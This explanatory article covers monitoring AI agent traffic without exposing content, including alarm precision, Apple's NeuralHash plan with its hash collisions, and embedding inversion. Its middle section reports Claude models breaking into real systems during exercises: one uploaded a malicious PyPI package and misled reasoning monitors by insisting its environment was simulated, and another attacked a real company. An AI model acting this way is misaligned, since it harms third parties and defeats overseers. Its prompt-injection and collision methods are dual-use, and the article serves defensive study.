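# Can AI agent traffic be monitored for attacks without exposing its content?

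## What monitoring an AI agent involves, and who should not see the content

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools, such as email, a web browser or a program that runs code. Each action it proposes or takes is a tool call, consisting of the tool's name and its arguments (for an email, the recipient, the text and any attachments). Monitoring an agent means checking what goes into it, what comes out and which tools it calls, to catch attacks, misuse and actions that nobody authorised. A monitor can do this before a call takes effect, or afterwards from a record.

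Monitoring an AI agent can expose the private material it works on. An agent that answers a lawyer's email has to read it, and a monitor that checks everything the agent reads will read it too. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to avoid this, from sharing short codes in place of messages to calculating on encrypted data. In 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced monitoring for business customers whose data they do not keep. These systems differ a lot in what they hide, from whom, and how many attacks they still catch.

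### One task, step by step

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent that is allowed to read its company's internal pricing documents. Its user has told it to send only the public version of a quotation to one named customer. The following version of the task adds a few invented details.

The user's typed request names the customer and sets the limits of what the agent may do, so nobody can judge whether the agent stayed within those limits without knowing the request.

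The agent then searches the mailbox and retrieves the customer's last email. An outsider wrote that email and could have put anything in it, including a line asking the agent for the internal price list. The email may also contain details about people who never agreed to monitoring.

Next, the agent proposes a tool call to send an email with a given text and file to a given address. The email has not been sent yet, so a monitor can still prevent harm. But the call alone is a poor basis for judgment, because an email with a PDF attached looks much the same whether the PDF is the public quotation or the internal one. The check needs the user's instructions, the recipient, the content and the source of the content together, as Luo and colleagues point out, and these are the most private parts of the task.

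Finally, the mail server returns a result, such as "sent", which goes back to the model as context for its next step. By then a monitor can only record what happened and perhaps stop later steps.

Ordinary logging software can record all of this. OpenTelemetry, an open project that publishes common formats for software logs, defines fields for the chat history, the name and arguments of each tool call, and the tool's response. A company that fills in every field has a full transcript. It could instead keep only metadata, meaning facts about a message other than its content, such as its time, size, sender or tool name. In the quotation example, the metadata would be roughly one mailbox search, one file read and one email sent, and it could be the same if the agent had leaked the internal prices.

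### What a monitor looks for

Three different problems can turn up in that trail, and they have different culprits.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads to try to make it act against its user's wishes. The line in the customer's email is an example. The attacker is an outsider, and the user is a victim. Criminals already do this for money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking group that planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment. The group obtained the credentials held there, including the vendor's API keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid AI model. It then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

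In deliberate misuse, the user is the attacker and the agent does what the user wants. A monitor that only compares the agent's actions with the user's request will therefore find nothing wrong. To detect the misuse, a monitor has to check the request against an outside rule about what is allowed.

The same report describes an espionage operation that targeted roughly fifty organisations, including several government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. The operators used a lead agent that split up the work of scouting and exploiting networks among many subagents running in parallel. They saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each new session could pick up where the last one stopped. They took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education-technology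 company, and the names, phone numbers and home addresses of citizens from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic banned the accounts. The report is good evidence that such operations exist, but it presents the most notable cases that Anthropic caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many go unnoticed.

An agent can also exceed its authority when neither its user nor an outsider means any harm. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to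 get into a security vendor's database. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught this behaviour, and says that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, do so reliably. The classifiers in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. But monitors that read the models' written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, even with full access to the content. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

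These incidents are a strong argument for monitoring agents, but a weaker one for monitoring customers' agents, because they happened in tests of Anthropic's own models with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Reading those transcripts also did not expose anyone's private correspondence. The espionage case is more relevant to the privacy question because the evidence was in customers' traffic.

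### Attacks that show only across many sessions

The espionage operation continued its work across sessions, which is a problem for any monitor that checks one exchange at a time and retains nothing. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation alone could come from a system administrator doing routine work.

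Repetition can also reveal an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Stolen API keys make attacks even harder to detect. Anthropic's threat report describes a hacktivist who rotated between stolen keys, so that the attack traffic blended in with that of the keys' legitimate owners.

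Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tried to measure the problem with a benchmark of two sets of 54 scenarios. For the harder set, a program reworded messages to remove suspicious phrasing but left the attack intact across sessions. One detector judged each session separately, and another received every message from every session, in order, in a single prompt. Both lost about half of their recall (the share of real attacks that a detector catches) on the harder set compared with the easier one. The second detector's drop is surprising because all the evidence fit in its context window with room to spare. A third detector kept only the fifty fragments it ranked as most informative, and its recall held up. The study was small and used one family of models with untuned prompts, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight.

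If the pattern holds, a monitor has to keep some information from past sessions, though perhaps not all of it. Fifty fragments expose much less content than a full log, but they are the fragments that look most incriminating, and in this design they are still readable text.

Memory also conflicts with zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. Many businesses rely on this promise. Anthropic decided that it could not detect patterns without keeping data, and from June 2026 it required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Its later system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing are both attempts to restore the memory without letting the provider's staff read it.

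### Where a monitor can sit, and whom it keeps out

There are four places from which someone could watch the quotation task.

| Place | What is readable there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device | Everything the agent handles on that device, before encryption | Work that the agent does on remote servers; other people's sessions |
| A company gateway (a server that carries all traffic between an employer's agents and the outside) | Requests, tool calls and results for all staff | Related attacks on other companies |
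| The model provider | Everything that goes into the model and comes out, for all customers | The effects of a tool call, apart from the result that comes back |
| The network | Addresses, times and sizes of messages | The content, as long as the traffic is encrypted |

The provider sees the widest range of activity and is the only one of the four that could notice the same attacker using the accounts of several companies. Monitoring on the device reaches the most private content. Checking content there, before encryption or after decryption, is called client-side scanning, and it has been controversial since long before AI agents existed.

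The parties that perhaps should not see the content include the model provider's staff, any outside security firm that does the checking, the cloud company that owns the servers, the network operator and the user's employer. The customer who wrote the email also has an interest in who sees it, and probably has no contract with most of these parties.

"Without exposing content" means something different for each party. Encryption in transit, already standard on the internet, hides content from the network operator by scrambling data so that only the computers at either end can read it. It does not hide content from the model provider, because the provider is at one of those ends.

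For the model provider, "without exposing its content" has to mean something weaker, because the provider's computers must process the prompt in readable form for the model to answer it. The provider can still limit what it stores and what its employees may look at. For example, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that when the system flags something, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert.

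The customer in that sentence is a company. An employee whose agent session sets off the alert may be glad that OpenAI's staff cannot read it, but less comfortable with the employer's security team reading it. Many businesses want this arrangement, though. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many customers, especially in regulated industries, said that their own people must review flags, because strict rules govern who may see content such as privileged legal material.

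An outside auditor can be given less access to the content. In the design by Luo and colleagues, the auditor receives only encrypted numbers and holds no key, but it can still see when requests arrive and how the data is laid out. The user also has to trust another piece of software, the controller, which reads everything to prepare the encrypted version.

### Hashes, embeddings, noise, and what an alarm reveals

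Most attempts to hide content replace it with something else, such as a hash, which is a short code computed from a file or text. The same input always gives the same code. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, the only practical way to recover the input from the code is to guess inputs and check them. Changing a single letter changes the code completely, so these hashes find only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar images the same or nearly the same code, so it can find edited copies. But two unrelated images can sometimes get the same code, which is called a collision.

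An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the meaning of a text. Similar texts have embeddings that lie close together, so a monitor can measure how near a new message is to known attacks even if they share no wording. The numbers are unreadable to a person, but they can still disclose sensitive content from the original text, so Luo and colleagues encrypt their embeddings.

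Differential privacy applies to results, not to individual messages. It sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one input, and the publisher meets that limit by adding random noise. In its standard form, changing one input can multiply the probability of any given result by at most e^ε. The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means more privacy. This suits totals, such as how many of a million sessions involved writing code, because one session hardly changes the total and a little noise can hide its effect.

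Differential privacy suits alarms badly, for a reason that applies to every system that claims to monitor without exposing content. A useful alarm must go off more often for attacks than for harmless calls, so whoever receives it learns at least that this call looked like an attack. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless calls. It is 90 times as likely to go off for an attack, which requires an ε of at least 4.5 for that single call. At a stricter setting of ε = 1, an alarm with the same 1% rate on harmless calls could catch no more than 2.7% of attacks.

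An alert usually includes an account and a time, so the recipient learns more than the fact that it was triggered. A severe hacking alert on a law firm's account on a Tuesday afternoon reveals something about the firm, even if the entire conversation is withheld. A designer can choose who receives this information and how detailed it is, but any alert will reveal some information.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

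An alarm reveals only one fact, and that fact is quite likely to be wrong. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, 100 of which are attacks. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate (the share of harmless items it wrongly flags) of 1%, which is pretty good by the standards of the field.

It catches 90 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless calls, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are attacks, is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. In general:

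precision = (recall × attack rate) ÷ (recall × attack rate + false positive rate × (1 − attack rate))

For even half of the alarms to be genuine, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.009% without lowering recall.

Published test scores tend to hide this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) looked at eleven evaluations of agent monitors, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Many papers summarise a detector's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. The made-up detector above would score 0.94 on a test set that is half attacks, but only 0.02 on the company's real traffic.

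Abbasi and colleagues then measured how the share of false alarms changes as attacks get rarer. One of their detectors, which reads only metadata, produced 12 false alarms for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacks. When 0.1% were attacks, only one alarm in 250 was genuine. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to read some of the content, namely the user's request and the arguments of each tool call. On one benchmark, at a 2% attack rate, most of its alarms would still be false, with between a tenth and a third genuine, depending on the language model used.

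The best monitor in *StepShield* (2026), another benchmark, had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. About 60% of its alarms were genuine at the benchmark's attack rate of 8.1%, but only 0.17% would be genuine at the made-up company's rate of one in ten thousand. Nobody has published a reliable attack rate for ordinary agent traffic, so it is hard to say which of these rates is closer to a real company's, though I would be surprised if it were as high as 8%.

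Operators usually respond by adding a second check. If the made-up company ran its 10,089 flagged calls through another detector with the same error rates, 81 attacks and about 100 harmless calls would remain, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. That optimistically assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, when they will often make mistakes on the same calls. When Anthropic searched for further incidents like the four break-ins, it first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

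Anthropic could do that because it held the transcripts and was free to read them. With private traffic, checking a false alarm means exposing harmless content. If a person opens every flagged call, the made-up company exposes 9,999 harmless calls a day to find 90 attacks. If nobody may open them, the company can't tell which flagged calls are attacks. A monitoring system that hides content therefore still needs a person or another program with permission to read flagged calls.

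## Apple's plan to match photos on phones, and hash collisions

In August 2021, Apple announced a system designed to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos people upload to iCloud Photos, while learning nothing about their other photos. Apple's reviewers would have been able to look at a user's flagged photos only after about thirty had built up in their account. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, so the system never ran. But Apple had published the design in detail, and the matching software was already on people's phones, where researchers could extract and test it.

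### From photo to voucher

Child safety organisations, chiefly the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, were to supply the list of known images. Apple cannot legally possess the images, so it would have received only their hashes. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) promised to use a hash only if at least two organisations under different governments had submitted it independently.

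Each phone would carry a copy of the list. Apple would first blind the list, scrambling its entries so that nobody could read them off the phone. The phone would compute a photo's NeuralHash only when the photo was about to go to iCloud Photos. A NeuralHash is Apple's perceptual hash, a string of 96 ones and zeros that a neural network derives from the image.

The phone would then compare the hash with the blinded list using private set intersection, a technique for finding what two lists have in common without revealing their other entries. In Apple's version, the phone would do the calculation, but the result would not reveal on the phone whether the photo had matched. The phone would put the result in an encrypted "safety voucher", along with the NeuralHash and a low-resolution copy of the photo, and upload the voucher with the photo.

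The voucher had two layers of encryption. Apple's servers could open the outer layer only if the photo matched the list. The inner layer needed a key that the servers did not have, and each matching voucher supplied one share of that key. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares, where any ten rebuild the secret and nine reveal nothing about it.

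The usual way to split a secret like this is to make it the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and to make each share another point on the curve. Just as it takes two points to determine a straight line, it takes thirty to determine a curve whose equation has powers up to x²⁹. Anyone with thirty shares can therefore work out the secret, while twenty-nine shares leave every possible value equally likely.

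The outer layer would open for every match, so the servers could have counted an account's matches before there were thirty. To prevent this, the phone would replace some real vouchers with synthetic ones that contained only noise. Below the threshold, the servers could not tell the synthetic vouchers from true matches.

Once an account passed the threshold, the servers could open only its matching vouchers. A second perceptual hash, independent of NeuralHash, would recheck the low-resolution copies. Then a reviewer at Apple would look at them and, if they showed abuse, disable the account and report it to NCMEC. The threshold would have kept reviewers out of everyone else's photos, but it would also have let someone with only a handful of known images go unnoticed.

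### Why thirty matches

Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and found three false matches with NCMEC's list. It found none in a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be safe, Apple assumed a much worse error rate of one in a million per photo and chose a match threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

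The arithmetic is simple if errors are independent, meaning that one false match does not make another more likely. Take a library of 100,000 photos, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches, λ, is 0.1. When λ is this small, the chance of getting at least t false matches is roughly

λᵗ ÷ t!

where t! means t × (t − 1) × … × 1. The chance is about 1 in 10 for at least one false match, 1 in 200 for at least two, and 1 in 12 million for at least five. Eight would already be rarer than one in a trillion. A threshold of thirty keeps the risk below that level even for a library of five million photos, which fits with Apple's statement that it assumed every library was larger than the largest real one.

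An error rate of one in a trillion per account would deal very well with the problem of frequent false alarms when offences are rare. Across a billion accounts, the chance of wrongly flagging anyone would be about one in a thousand.

But the photos in a library are not independent, because people take many pictures of the same few faces and places. If NeuralHash does badly on one type of picture, false matches will cluster in the accounts of people who take a lot of that type. Deliberate false matches are an even bigger problem for the calculation, because an attacker who can make one can use the same method to make thirty.

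### Artificial collisions

On 18 August 2021, a GitHub user under the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash taken from Apple's software. Cory Cornelius soon used it to construct two different images with the same hash. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* recounts this and answers the question in its title with "Not much".

Struppek and colleagues studied the weakness more systematically in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022). They changed an image in ways a viewer would not notice so that it had the same NeuralHash as a different image of their choosing. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that someone could incriminate a user by sending them an innocent-looking picture with the same hash as illegal content.

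The attacker would need at least thirty pictures that match entries on Apple's list, though, not just two images that match each other. The blinding hid those entries, so the attacker would have to get the hashes some other way, for example from known abuse images, which are a crime to possess in most countries. The attacker would also have to get the pictures into the victim's iCloud library.

PhotoDNA, the Microsoft hash that NCMEC and many large platforms use to find CSAM, has the same weakness. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) describes attacks that produced exact collisions in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. People can also alter a known image so it no longer matches.

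### Apple's replies

Apple responded to the first collision within a day or so. According to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*, the company said the extracted code was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret. It also said a second hash and human reviewers would catch false matches.

The argument about the generic version was weak. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Vice that he expected collisions in the final system too. Later tests by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel support him. They found that a newer NeuralHash, which appeared on Macs in early 2024, had error rates very similar to the old version's.

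The second hash was a better reply, because an image built to fool NeuralHash would not necessarily fool a different algorithm, and an attacker cannot easily practise against one that runs only on Apple's servers. This works as long as the second algorithm stays secret. *neuralhash collisions* (2021), published by the image-recognition company Roboflow, warned against relying on that secrecy. It also left open how hard it would be to make a picture that fooled both hashes and looked like abuse material to a reviewer.

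Human review mainly protects people from false accusations. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, told Vice that an attacker could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images. The pictures under review would indeed mostly come from the attacker, but crossing the threshold would also let reviewers see any of the victim's own photos that had matched by accident, which would otherwise have stayed encrypted.

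Human review doesn't protect the privacy of someone whose own photos cause false matches, because the reviewer has to look at the photos to clear them. Apple relied on the threshold to prevent this, so the rate of accidental collisions matters.

There is no public evidence that collisions made Apple withdraw. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decision to a backlash from privacy groups, whose main fear was that governments would force other images onto the list. It also quotes Apple's explanation from August 2023 that it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

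### Natural collisions

The day after the extraction, Roboflow published the results of a search for accidental collisions in ImageNet, a large public collection of photos for training image-recognition software. Its co-founder Brad Dwyer hashed 1,431,168 images and compared them all with one another. Apart from exact duplicates, he found 595 collisions. Almost all were between copies of the same picture with a different watermark, size or crop, which NeuralHash is designed to match. But two pairs showed unrelated things. A photo of a nail had the same hash as one of a ski, and a photo of a hatchet had the same hash as one of a nematode worm.

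That is two accidental collisions in about 1.02 trillion distinct pairs, or one in 512 billion. Roboflow gives the total as 2 trillion because it counts each pair twice. If the 96 bits behaved like fair coin tosses, the chance of finding any collision in ImageNet would be less than one in 10 quadrillion.

Apple did not say how many hashes were on the list, so it is hard to tell whether the ImageNet result agrees with Apple's own test. The error rates per comparison would be the same if the list had about 15,000 entries, but Apple's would be about 65 times lower than the ImageNet rate if it had a million. Dwyer thought the two results were plausibly consistent and said NeuralHash did better than he had expected.

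NeuralHash produces false collisions much more often for faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 celebrity portraits and found twelve pairs of visibly different pictures with identical NeuralHashes. That is one in 1.7 billion pairs, about 300 times the rate for ImageNet. They found no false collisions in the same number of photos without people. They call the portrait pairs the first natural collisions for NeuralHash, overlooking the ImageNet pairs.

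Portraits probably collide more often because their hashes are concentrated in a small part of the possible values. In the hashes of photos without people, each of the 96 bits was 1 about half the time. In the hashes of portraits, 30 of the bits leaned strongly towards 1 or 0, and many bits were correlated with each other.

This clustering could undermine Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure. In an extreme case, the list would hold a million portraits like these and a user's library would hold nothing else. Each photo would then have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false match, far above the one in a million that Apple assumed. A library of 50,000 photos would average 29 false matches, so close to half of such accounts would reach the threshold of thirty.

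The celebrity portrait example shows that the system's safety margin depended heavily on what was in the photos, and Apple tested its list only against 100 million unspecified photographs and one set of pornography. The example does not show that the system would have flagged many innocent people, because real libraries and real abuse images are much more varied than celebrity portraits, which mostly show one face from the front. The second hash should also reject many of the false matches before a reviewer sees them.

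Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also estimate that about 5% of 100 million portraits would share a hash with a different portrait. This estimate cannot be compared with Apple's three false matches in 100 million, because it covers matches between any two portraits, while Apple counted only matches between photos and a fixed list.

The results on missed matches may matter more for systems in use today. The portraits included at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates that should have matched. NeuralHash missed 65% of them, but the test counted only identical hashes as matches. Accepting near-matches would catch more. PhotoDNA accepts near-matches, and its operator decides how close two hashes must be. At a strict setting, it missed 24% of the duplicates and produced one false pair, while at a looser setting it missed 18% and produced 32 false pairs. In 2008, Microsoft, NCMEC and PhotoDNA's co-creator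 Hany Farid had set a target of missing no more than 1%.

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results and was looking into solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Apple has not said what it is for.

### What a hash gives away about a picture

A hash that can recognise an edited copy of a picture has to preserve some information about the picture. *Inverting PhotoDNA* (Athalye, 2021) used a neural network to turn 144-byte PhotoDNA hashes into thumbnail-quality pictures in which the rough shapes of bodies and faces were visible. This disproved Microsoft's claim that nobody could use a PhotoDNA hash to recreate an image. Most of Athalye's published examples were hand-picked for quality, so the typical result is worse. Deryck and colleagues also recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA hashes in 2026.

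Hawkes and colleagues also tried to reconstruct images from their hashes, using several hash functions including PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Meta's PDQ. They worked with celebrity portraits and modest hardware, and their reconstructions often showed the right hair colour, hair length and face shape. They then hashed each reconstruction and compared the result with the original image's hash. On average, 74% of the bits matched for PhotoDNA, 66% for NeuralHash and 60% for PDQ.

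Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because two unrelated pictures would agree on about half of their bits by chance. Hawkes and colleagues interpret a score of 50% as half of the image's features correctly reconstructed, but it could mean that the attack recovered nothing. A score of 60% is only a little better.

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had some success reconstructing images from hashes, but only with PhotoDNA and only for handwritten digits and celebrity portraits, where all the pictures have a similar layout. Their method failed on a more varied collection, and even the reconstructed faces were not good enough to recognise the person.

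The variety of the pictures probably explains much of the disagreement. A network trained only on portraits will turn any hash into a plausible portrait, so part of the resemblance comes from its training and not from the hash. Variety can't explain all of the disagreement, because Athalye got good results from a network trained on a large and varied collection. Hash length also matters, since PhotoDNA's hash has 1,152 bits and can store more detail than NeuralHash's, which has 96.

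Struppek and colleagues tried to guess from an image's NeuralHash alone what type of thing the image showed, and for some categories they were right up to 52% of the time. Together, the experiments suggest that a perceptual hash can reveal a picture's subject and rough layout, but they are poor evidence that a stranger could identify someone from it.

Even a rough outline can be harmful if the picture is intimate. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people submit hashes of nude or sexual images taken of them before they turned 18, so that participating platforms can remove copies. The service received 89,000 hashes in 2023. Its website told users that nobody could recreate their images from the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice to say that this was false, and had received no reply when they published.

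They recommend private set intersection, so that a platform would learn only about the hashes that match something it stores. Apple's abandoned system already had this protection, so in this respect it would have leaked less than a service that is still running. The NeuralHash was inside the encrypted voucher, and Apple could read it only if the photo matched and the account had passed the threshold.

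### From photos to agents

A company could use similar matching on the files that its agents open, with a list of known malicious attachments in place of known abuse images. This would catch attachments that criminals had used before but miss new ones, because matching finds only items on the list and close copies of them. In the quotation example, the line asking for the internal price list would probably get through, since the attacker could write a new one for that customer's email. Fingerprints of text can extend the method to reworded prompts, but they still need a known example to compare with.

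Apple's threshold is also a poor fit for many attacks on agents. People who collect abuse images tend to have a lot of them, so Apple could reasonably wait for thirty matches. But a single successful prompt injection can make an agent send out the price list, and a monitor that waited for thirty matches would catch it too late. A threshold makes more sense against attackers who keep sending variations of the same prompt.

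For everything else, the monitor has to act on a single match, so each collision can send an innocent file to a reviewer. Suppose a company's agents open a million files a day and the error rate is the one in a million that Apple assumed. The reviewer would see about one innocent file a day. That is few enough to check by hand, but at a law firm the file could be a client's confession. An outsider could also cause a false match on purpose. Agents open attachments from strangers, so anyone able to build a collision could email one to the firm and get a reviewer to read that message and whatever part of the client's file is needed to understand it.

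## Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings can help a monitor catch reworded attacks that hash matching would miss. The monitor can store the embeddings of past attacks and look for new messages with similar embeddings. It can also group similar sessions, which might link several accounts to one attacker, or pass the embeddings to a small classifier that costs far less to run than a language model.

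Companies often use an outside database service to store and search embeddings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer sends the service only embeddings. The service finds the nearest match and returns its position in the list, and the customer looks up the text on its own computers. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) reports that people traditionally thought this protected privacy. They reasoned that an embedding keeps the meaning of a text but discards its wording. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) still describes this as a common assumption.

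Early attacks gave people little reason to doubt that embeddings hide the text they were made from. One attack recovered only an unordered set of words. When Morris and colleagues tested another, the text it recovered scored 1 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with the original.

### Guess, compare and correct

The attacker in the 2023 study has an embedding and wants the text behind it. Trying every possible text is hopeless, but the attacker can check any particular guess by running it through the same embedding model and comparing the two results. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower the further apart they point. The attacker therefore looks for the text x that makes

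cos(φ(x), e)

as large as possible, where e is the target embedding and φ(x) is the embedding of the guess.

Morris and colleagues built a program for this, Vec2Text, from two neural networks. The first turns the target embedding into a rough guess at the text. The second takes the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and produces a better guess. The second step then repeats with the new guess. In one example, the hidden text was a Wikipedia sentence about a German artist. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birthplace and date of birth, and its embedding had a similarity of 0.85 to the target. The fourth guess matched the hidden text exactly, including the punctuation.

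The main test used Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, or roughly 24 English words. The embeddings came from GTR, an openly available model. Vec2Text's first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, it recovered 41% of the passages exactly, and 92% when it pursued several candidate guesses at once.

This is less surprising given how much an embedding can hold. A 32-token text from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens takes at most 480 bits to store. A GTR embedding has 768 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits at the usual 32 bits each. That is about fifty times the space needed for the exact wording, and nothing in the training requires the embedding to discard that wording.

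Hospital notes were a harder test because the networks had trained on Wikipedia. The notes came from a public medical collection in which researchers had replaced the patients' real names with invented ones. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes exactly. Some misses were close, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". However, Morris and colleagues had cut every note to 32 tokens and kept only those containing a name, so the 89% does not measure how often names would leak from whole medical records.

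### Later tests of Vec2Text

Seputis and Langerak reran the Wikipedia test and got 94%. They used the networks the original team had released, so their result confirms the measurement but doesn't show how easily someone else could train such a system.

Their other results were more mixed. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embedding model, the original team had reported exactly recovering 60.9% of passages about 32 tokens long, using a network that it never released. Seputis and Langerak had to substitute a network trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and recovery fell to 4.8%. On passages of about 81 tokens, the same network matched the originally reported results. Vec2Text seems to work well only on texts about as long as the ones it was trained on. It also did worse than originally reported on several unfamiliar kinds of text. On biomedical documents, for instance, its BLEU score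 was 8.6 instead of 22.8. Seputis and Langerak suspect that the original team used different versions of the network and small samples.

Elaasar and Lopes trained their own networks to attack GTR and two newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of short pieces of code, ignoring capitalization. The corresponding recovery rates were 31.6%, 18.5% and 7.0% for Mistral's model, and 14.8%, 11.1% and 6.0% for GTR.

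These rates are well below 92%, but the attack was also much weaker, with at most five rounds of correction and only one candidate at a time. The two newer models do not look safer than GTR in this test, since both leaked more in every category. Repetitive phrasing probably explains part of the health result. Many health questions start with "What are the symptoms of", which a network could guess without much help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well the network would do without an embedding.

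### What the attacker needs

Vec2Text needs access to the embedding model, millions of example texts paired with their embeddings, and separate training for each embedding model. Someone who runs a monitor can meet these requirements without much difficulty. The monitor has to embed messages and known attacks with the same model to compare them, so its operator will normally have access to that model and can use it to make as many pairs as needed. Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million passages at $35, and their slowest training run took about two days on four graphics processors.

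These requirements matter more for an attacker who steals a database of embeddings and knows little about their source. Researchers have since relaxed them. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) removed the need for access to the target model by training a stand-in on leaked pairs of text and embeddings. *ALGEN* (2025) needed only a few leaked pairs, while earlier attacks had used between 100,000 and 5 million.

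*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, a method that doesn't need training for each embedding model. An ordinary language model proposes ways to continue a sentence, and the program keeps the 30 candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target. It then starts another search from the best result. A correction network revises the wording. This network needs training only once. It was trained on guesses for a single embedding model and also improved the guesses for three others. The attacker still needs to be able to query the target model.

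ZSinvert is less precise than Vec2Text. On 32-token web passages, it scored between 50 and 60 out of 100 on word-level F1, which combines the share of the original words it recovered with the share of its output words that were correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that a thief does not need the exact words, and they tested this on the openings of real Enron emails. In one email, with the subject "St. Lucie County", the writer mentioned printing and being excited about "that picture making money". The reconstruction was garbled but contained St. Lucie, the printing and the profitable picture. GPT-4 judged that between 82% and 92% of the reconstructions, depending on the embedding model, leaked "any information". This is a low standard, since revealing that an email was about a promotion would meet it.

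*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs only queries to the target model, without training or leaked pairs. The paper also states that every reconstruction attack it reviews needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, needed neither. They assumed a thief who has only a large set of embeddings from an unknown model. Different models give the same text different numbers, but the distances between texts follow a similar pattern. Jha and colleagues trained a network to translate embeddings from the unknown model into those of a familiar one. It learned to produce translations that another network could not tell from real embeddings, that preserved the distances between texts, and that gave the original embeddings when translated back. The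 thief can then use an existing method such as ZSinvert to recover text from the translated embeddings.

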